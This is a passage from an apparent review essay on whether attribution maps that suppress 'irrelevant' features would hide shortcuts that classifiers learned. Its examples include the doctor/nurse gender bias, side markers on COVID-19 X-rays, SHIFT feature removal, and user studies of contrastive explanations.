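People may label a feature irrelevant even when the network depends on it. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) had crowdworkers label features of each class as "core" or "spurious", then added noise to the regions where each feature was active. For the class "band aid", noise on one core feature's region lowered accuracy by 6 points, while about the same amount of noise on a spurious feature's region lowered it by 43. For "titi", a kind of monkey, the losses were 2 and 38 points. The workers had judged what should matter, so a map that followed their labels would have hidden the regions the network depended on most.

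A separate list for each class would be better, but each list would also have to be specific to the model. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* found that one network used text as a cue for the apple variety "granny smith", while the same test on two other networks showed no sign of this.

Such lists would need reliable measurements for individual classes, and those measurements are scarce. ImageNet has 50 validation pictures per class, so one changed answer moves a class's accuracy by 2 points. The version of CLIP that lost 4.4 points overall gained 12 points on cartons, a difference of six pictures.

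Retraining adds another source of error. In the study of blurred faces, accuracy fell by 12.8 points for Eskimo dogs and rose by 16.9 for Siberian huskies, although most pictures of either breed contain no human face. Top-5 accuracy hardly changed. The two breeds look so alike that the choice between them is nearly arbitrary, and the retrained networks chose husky more often. The changes in accuracy therefore don't measure the effect of faces on each breed.

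### What an edit can miss or add

An edited picture needs a comparison picture that went through the same processing. Xiao and colleagues' same-class backgrounds and the painted-over sticky notes both provide one. Edits made by image generators need a similar control. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) used a generator to make pictures of unusual things, and passed some of the ordinary pictures through it as well so that both kinds would share its artefacts. The paper also reports that clear pictures of unusual things are hard to generate, and its rejected attempts suggest that generators tend to fall back on familiar arrangements.

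Even a careful control can't separate all the effects of changing a background. Bersch and colleagues acknowledge that an object may look wrong in a new scene for reasons unrelated to whether it belongs there, such as lighting. If the bird classifier that uses a wall to correct for sunlight failed on such a picture, the failure would show that the wall matters to the model, but not that the wall is evidence for either class.

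Removing an object can also leave traces of it. Hosseini and colleagues deleted the image patches that contained an object, then asked whether the object was there. Qwen2-VL answered yes for 50 per cent of pictures with a related cue and 37 per cent of those without one, compared with 7 per cent for an entirely black picture. The cue clearly raised the rate, but the high rate without it is hard to interpret, because the model had rarely if ever been trained on pictures with missing patches and the gap may have preserved the object's outline.

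Accuracy is a coarse measure, because it changes only when the answer does. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) replaced the object in a picture with a different one and asked vision-language models whether the original object was present. The models wrongly answered yes in 27 to 63 per cent of cases. The edits affected how strongly the models favoured an answer, but often not enough to change it. A test of whether a face belongs in a map of the "lab coat" logit should therefore record that logit and those of its main rivals before and after the edit.

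Finally, researchers can edit only the cues they already suspect a model uses. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) points out that real data contain several shortcuts and any collection of edits covers only some of them. Li and colleagues also found that training a model to rely less on one shortcut often made it rely more on another, so a cue that the model did not use before retraining may need to be tested again. Attribution maps can help researchers find cues to test. In Li and colleagues' maps of ResNet-50, the watermark stood out in the pictures of cartons, and a rule that dimmed text in every class would have removed that clue.

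## Audits and user studies: what people need to see

Attribution maps have exposed several shortcuts like the watermark on the cartons. In the best-known cases, the feature that revealed the shortcut was a face or a printed letter, and a rule that suppresses generic features would have dimmed it.

### Doctors, nurses and faces

*Grad-CAM* (2016), which introduced the method of that name, describes an early case. The researchers further trained VGG-16, a network already trained on ImageNet, to tell doctors from nurses, using the top 250 pictures of each from a popular image search engine. The network did well on other pictures from the search engine but classified only 82 per cent of the test pictures correctly. Grad-CAM maps highlighted people's faces and hair, and the network had mistaken several female doctors for nurses and male nurses for doctors.

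The search results were the likely cause, since 78 per cent of the doctors in them were men and 93 per cent of the nurses were women. Labelling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would be right 85.5 per cent of the time on such pictures, regardless of clothing.

The researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training set and kept the number of pictures per class the same. The retrained network correctly classified 90 per cent of a more balanced test set. In the published examples, its maps highlight white coats and stethoscopes on doctors and short sleeves on nurses. Both networks correctly recognised a nurse in one picture, so only the maps showed that the first had used the face and the second the sleeves.

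If the first network's maps had suppressed faces and hair, the next most important region, perhaps the sleeves, would have been shown in the brightest colour, because software usually scales a heatmap's colours to its highest value. The network would then have seemed to recognise nurses by their uniforms. The researchers would still have known that it did worse on the test pictures, but the maps would have misled them about why.

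This was a small experiment. The paper shows a few maps without counting how many highlighted a face, and the added pictures may have helped in ways unrelated to gender. Maps can also suggest bias where there is none. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* (2020) also studied doctors and nurses, and tried to measure bias from Grad-CAM maps. When the maps were imperfect, one of its measures greatly overestimated the bias of an unbiased network. That supports the complaint about clutter, because a highlighted face may mean nothing. Comparing the network's accuracy on men and women is a better test, but someone has to suspect gender bias before running it.

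### Suppression by name and by measured effect

Whether suppression would have hidden the gender bias depends on how the rule selects features. If it selects them by name, it dims every face detector in every picture. Selecting them by measured effect dims only those that barely change the score, or the difference between scores, that the map is meant to explain.

Imagine that the biased network labels a female doctor as a nurse, and that three features contribute to its logits.

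| Feature | Doctor | Nurse | Nurse's lead over doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face and hair | −1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| White coat and stethoscope | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Hospital corridor | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Logit | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |

Suppressing features by name hides the face and hair. The remaining features favour "doctor", so the map can't show why the network answered "nurse". Suppressing features by their effect on the lead of "nurse" hides only the corridor and keeps the face and hair, which explain the mistake. Feature-gradient gating also uses a feature's effect, though on a single logit, and it would brighten the face in the map for "nurse".

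Judging features by their effect can still hide the bias when the network's prediction is correct. Suppose the stethoscope is easier to see in another photograph of the same woman and raises the doctor logit enough to correct the answer. Her face still lowers that logit by 1.0, so the gate would dim the face, and a contrastive map that replaces negative values with zero would leave it out. Both maps would show the stethoscope as evidence for "doctor" but not the woman's face as evidence against it. An auditor would need a map with a second colour for counter-evidence, or the map for "nurse" beside the map for "doctor".

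The choice of rival class can also hide the bias. When Jacovi and colleagues compared paralegals with composers instead of attorneys, gender almost disappeared from the explanation.

### Letters and arrows on COVID-19 X-rays

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt the kind of classifier many groups had published early in the pandemic. Like those groups, they took X-rays with and without COVID-19 from different sources. The 408 positive X-rays came from a collection of images from scientific papers and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from one US hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

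The classifiers did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain. Training on the Spanish X-rays and testing on the first collection produced a similar loss, even though the Spanish positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler networks did no better. The gap also remained when the researchers counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

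The classifiers' attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but frequently highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the sources. They also highlighted arrows, other annotations and the edges of the image. DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The marker style more common in positive X-rays raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the other style lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect.

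A rule that dimmed text and backgrounds would have hidden many of these clues and left the lungs, where a doctor would hope to see the evidence. Testing the classifiers at another hospital might not have exposed every fault either. Networks could detect a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in both collections, so a classifier could use these as shortcuts and still do well elsewhere.

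Later work suggests that the problem extends beyond these datasets. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that models for other diseases also learn from patients' positions and text annotations, and that adding more data does not necessarily help. In 2023, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that each respond to one kind of shortcut. If such a network can tell the positive X-rays in a dataset from the negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, contained shortcuts in sharpness and contrast, but three datasets curated by medical professionals did not. Sharpness and contrast can affect the whole image, so a heatmap of regions may not show them even without suppression.

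These findings matter for feature-gradient gating because Šula tested it on a COVID-19 X-ray classifier. All three of his faithfulness measures compare the map with the classifier's output. If the classifier relied on a side marker, a map that highlighted the marker should score better than one that highlighted only the lungs. The gated map's better scores therefore don't show whether the gate emphasized signs of disease or markers.

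If the gate dimmed text on X-rays as it did on ImageNet pictures, it could hide the classifier's use of a shortcut. With Šula's X-ray settings, a patch two deviations below the median keeps only about 2 per cent of its weight, so a marker that counted against the predicted diagnosis would almost vanish from the map. Swapping markers between images, as DeGrave and colleagues did, would show whether the classifier used them. A researcher could then check how the gate weighted them.

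Audits like these prove that the danger exists, but we can't infer from them how often a dimmed letter or face is a fault rather than clutter. DeGrave and colleagues deliberately studied a way of collecting data that made shortcuts very likely, and researchers are more likely to publish an audit when it finds a problem.

### Judging features irrelevant and removing them

Hiding an unwanted feature in a map does not help the people the model misjudges. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SHIFT that removes such features from the model instead. This requires the same kind of judgement as hiding them, because a person still decides which features are irrelevant.

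They trained a classifier on top of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses using short biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted profession perfectly, and the labels didn't indicate which of the two the classifier was supposed to learn.

SHIFT first estimates how much removing each SAE feature would change the classifier's loss, and keeps the features with large effects, 67 in this case. The researchers read the passages that activated each feature most strongly, looked at which words its removal made more or less likely, and judged whether it was related to the profession. They rejected 55 features, including some that promote words associated with women, and set them to zero inside the model.

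The table gives the results on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50 per cent means no relationship.

| Classifier | Correct profession | Matches gender | Profession, worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed by judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
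| The same, then retrained on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed for their effect on gender accuracy | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The fourth row gives, for comparison, the results of choosing the features with gender labels from the balanced data. Choosing them by the researchers' judgement, without those labels, worked equally well on average and better for the worst group. People can evidently make good decisions from features' names, as long as they first see every feature with a large measured effect.

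A tool that suppressed gender features as irrelevant to the profession would have kept them off the list, leaving the researchers with nothing to remove. Worse, if the researchers had hidden the 55 rejected features only in the display, it would have shown 12 sensible features about professions while the classifier's predictions still matched gender 87.4 per cent of the time. Once those 55 features are removed from the classifier, an explanation can accurately leave them out.

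SHIFT depends on the SAEs capturing whatever the model uses. Marks and colleagues report that their SAEs missed 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations, and nobody could inspect features in that remainder. They also tried single neurons but couldn't interpret them well enough to decide which to remove. The test involved only two professions and one small model, and the researchers judged the features themselves.

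For images, *From What to How* (2025) also measures how important each of CLIP's SAE features is to a prediction and how well it matches the meaning a person would expect. The features most worth auditing would be the important ones that match poorly, and a map that suppressed features whose names seem irrelevant to the class would hide many of them.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, use SAE features to find unwanted concepts in chest X-rays automatically. They tested this on detecting a collapsed lung, where the shortcut was the chest drain that doctors insert to treat one. They penalized the model during training for relying on the unwanted concept, and accuracy for the worst-affected group rose to its upper limit. The method needs a measure of the model's reliance on the drain before it can reduce that reliance.

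### Whether people explain by contrast

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) argues that contrastive maps, which explain why a model chose one class over another, are closer to how humans explain things than maps that explain a class by itself. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) had already tested a version of this claim with text.

One study used 100 biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Three people marked the words in each biography that explained why the person was, say, a nurse, and three marked the words that explained why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. They marked about 8 words on average for the first task and about 4 for the second. One surgeon's biography mentioned a medical degree and training in facial surgery. The medical degree helped explain why the person was a surgeon, but not why they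 were a surgeon rather than a physician.

The shorter selections were still the same kind of explanation, since people who had received different questions agreed about as well as people who had received the same one. Eberle and colleagues then compared these selections with contrastive and ordinary attributions from three families of language model. Both matched the human selections about equally well, differing by at most 0.06 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

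One reason is that the two kinds of attribution were often similar, with rank correlations of about 0.9 for RoBERTa, about 0.75 for GPT-2 and between 0.38 and 0.62 for T5. For RoBERTa, they were more alike when its predictions were more certain. With only five classes, there may also have been less shared evidence to subtract than in a classifier that distinguishes hundreds of similar species.

The people in this study explained a label they had been given, not a model's decision. None of them marked a gendered word, although gendered words were among the five most important words for some of the models' predictions, especially for nurses and surgeons. Removing those words from the attributions would have brought the attributions closer to the human selections, but it would also have hidden what the models had used. How closely a map resembles a human explanation is therefore a poor test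 of whether it would help an auditor.

### Whether contrast improves people's decisions

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) measured how people used the explanations. The 628 participants read descriptions of fictional people and chose the best of seven exercises for each. They answered 5 questions alone, then 14 with or without help from a simulated AI system, then 5 more alone. The system's suggestions were right 71.4 per cent of the time.

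An ordinary explanation listed every reason for the suggested exercise. A contrastive one named the exercise that many people would choose instead and gave only the reasons that separated the two. For example, for a retired woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible, the reason given for suggesting pilates over resistance training was that pilates did more for flexibility. Some participants saw the suggestion contrasted with a randomly chosen exercise, while others chose an exercise first and then saw the suggestion contrasted with their choice.

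| Explanation | Correct afterwards, without help | Correct with help | Wrong suggestions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrast with the likely human choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice | 43% | 57% | 59% |

Participants who had seen the contrast with the likely human choice later scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than those who had seen ordinary explanations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). Those who had received no help scored 32 per cent, and those who had seen a contrast with a randomly chosen rival scored 41 per cent. The random-rival result suggests that the choice of rival matters, although the difference from the likely human choice was not quite significant.

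Contrastive explanations did not significantly change accuracy during the task, and they did not help people reject wrong suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, people with help chose the right exercise 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that contrast may not have helped because the explanation always compared a wrong suggestion with an even worse exercise, which made the suggestion look good. A map that compares two wrong classes could mislead in the same way.

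The experiment supports using contrast to teach people about a task. It is much weaker evidence about auditing, because the reasons came from a model of an expert's choices and could not expose a shortcut. The alternative used for comparison was also a prediction of what people would choose, whereas in methods such as Finer-CAM it comes from the classifier. Someone who wonders why a bird isn't a sparrow may learn little from a map that compares it with a species they have never heard of.

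### Studies with images

The Grad-CAM paper also found that making a map more specific to a class helped people tell which class it explained. In its study, 43 online workers saw maps for pictures that each contained two kinds of object, and had to say which kind the map explained. They were right 44 per cent of the time with guided backpropagation alone, which hardly depends on the class, and 61 per cent when it was combined with Grad-CAM to focus on one class.

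In a second test, 54 workers compared maps from VGG-16 and AlexNet, a less accurate network, on pictures that both had classified correctly. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive scores favour VGG-16, the average rating was 1.27 with the combined maps and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. The workers could tell which network was generally better, but this doesn't show that they could find a particular fault in either.

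*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a larger experiment with a task closer to auditing. Its 1,150 participants studied examples of a classifier's decisions, with or without explanations, and then predicted its decisions on other pictures. A control group saw maps of what was visually striking, which carried no information about the classifier, and predicted its decisions less accurately than people who saw no maps. This result supports removing content unrelated to the model from attribution maps. But if suppression hides information the model used, the map may mislead people in the same way.

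Two studies measure other things. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) had 43 people name the object in a picture from a heatmap and a masked version of the picture, then choose the clearest map. The instructions favoured maps that picked out relevant pixels without covering too much of the picture. A map that correctly showed a classifier relying on the background would do badly on the naming task, because the object would be hidden. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision rated whether maps contained enough information and whether they trusted the classification. A tidy map that increased trust in a biased classifier would score well on the trust scale, even though it would have failed as an audit tool.

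None of these studies asked people to look for a model's faults using maps with and without generic features suppressed. The cat and dog classifiers from the watermark study would suit this test because some had learned to rely on the watermark and others had not. Participants could see ordinary, contrastive or suppressed maps and say which classifiers relied on the watermark. Researchers would need to count both the faults people caught and their false alarms. Maps that hid watermarks by name should produce few false alarms but would give people no way to catch the fault. Ordinary maps might not do much better, since they highlighted the watermark for every classifier.
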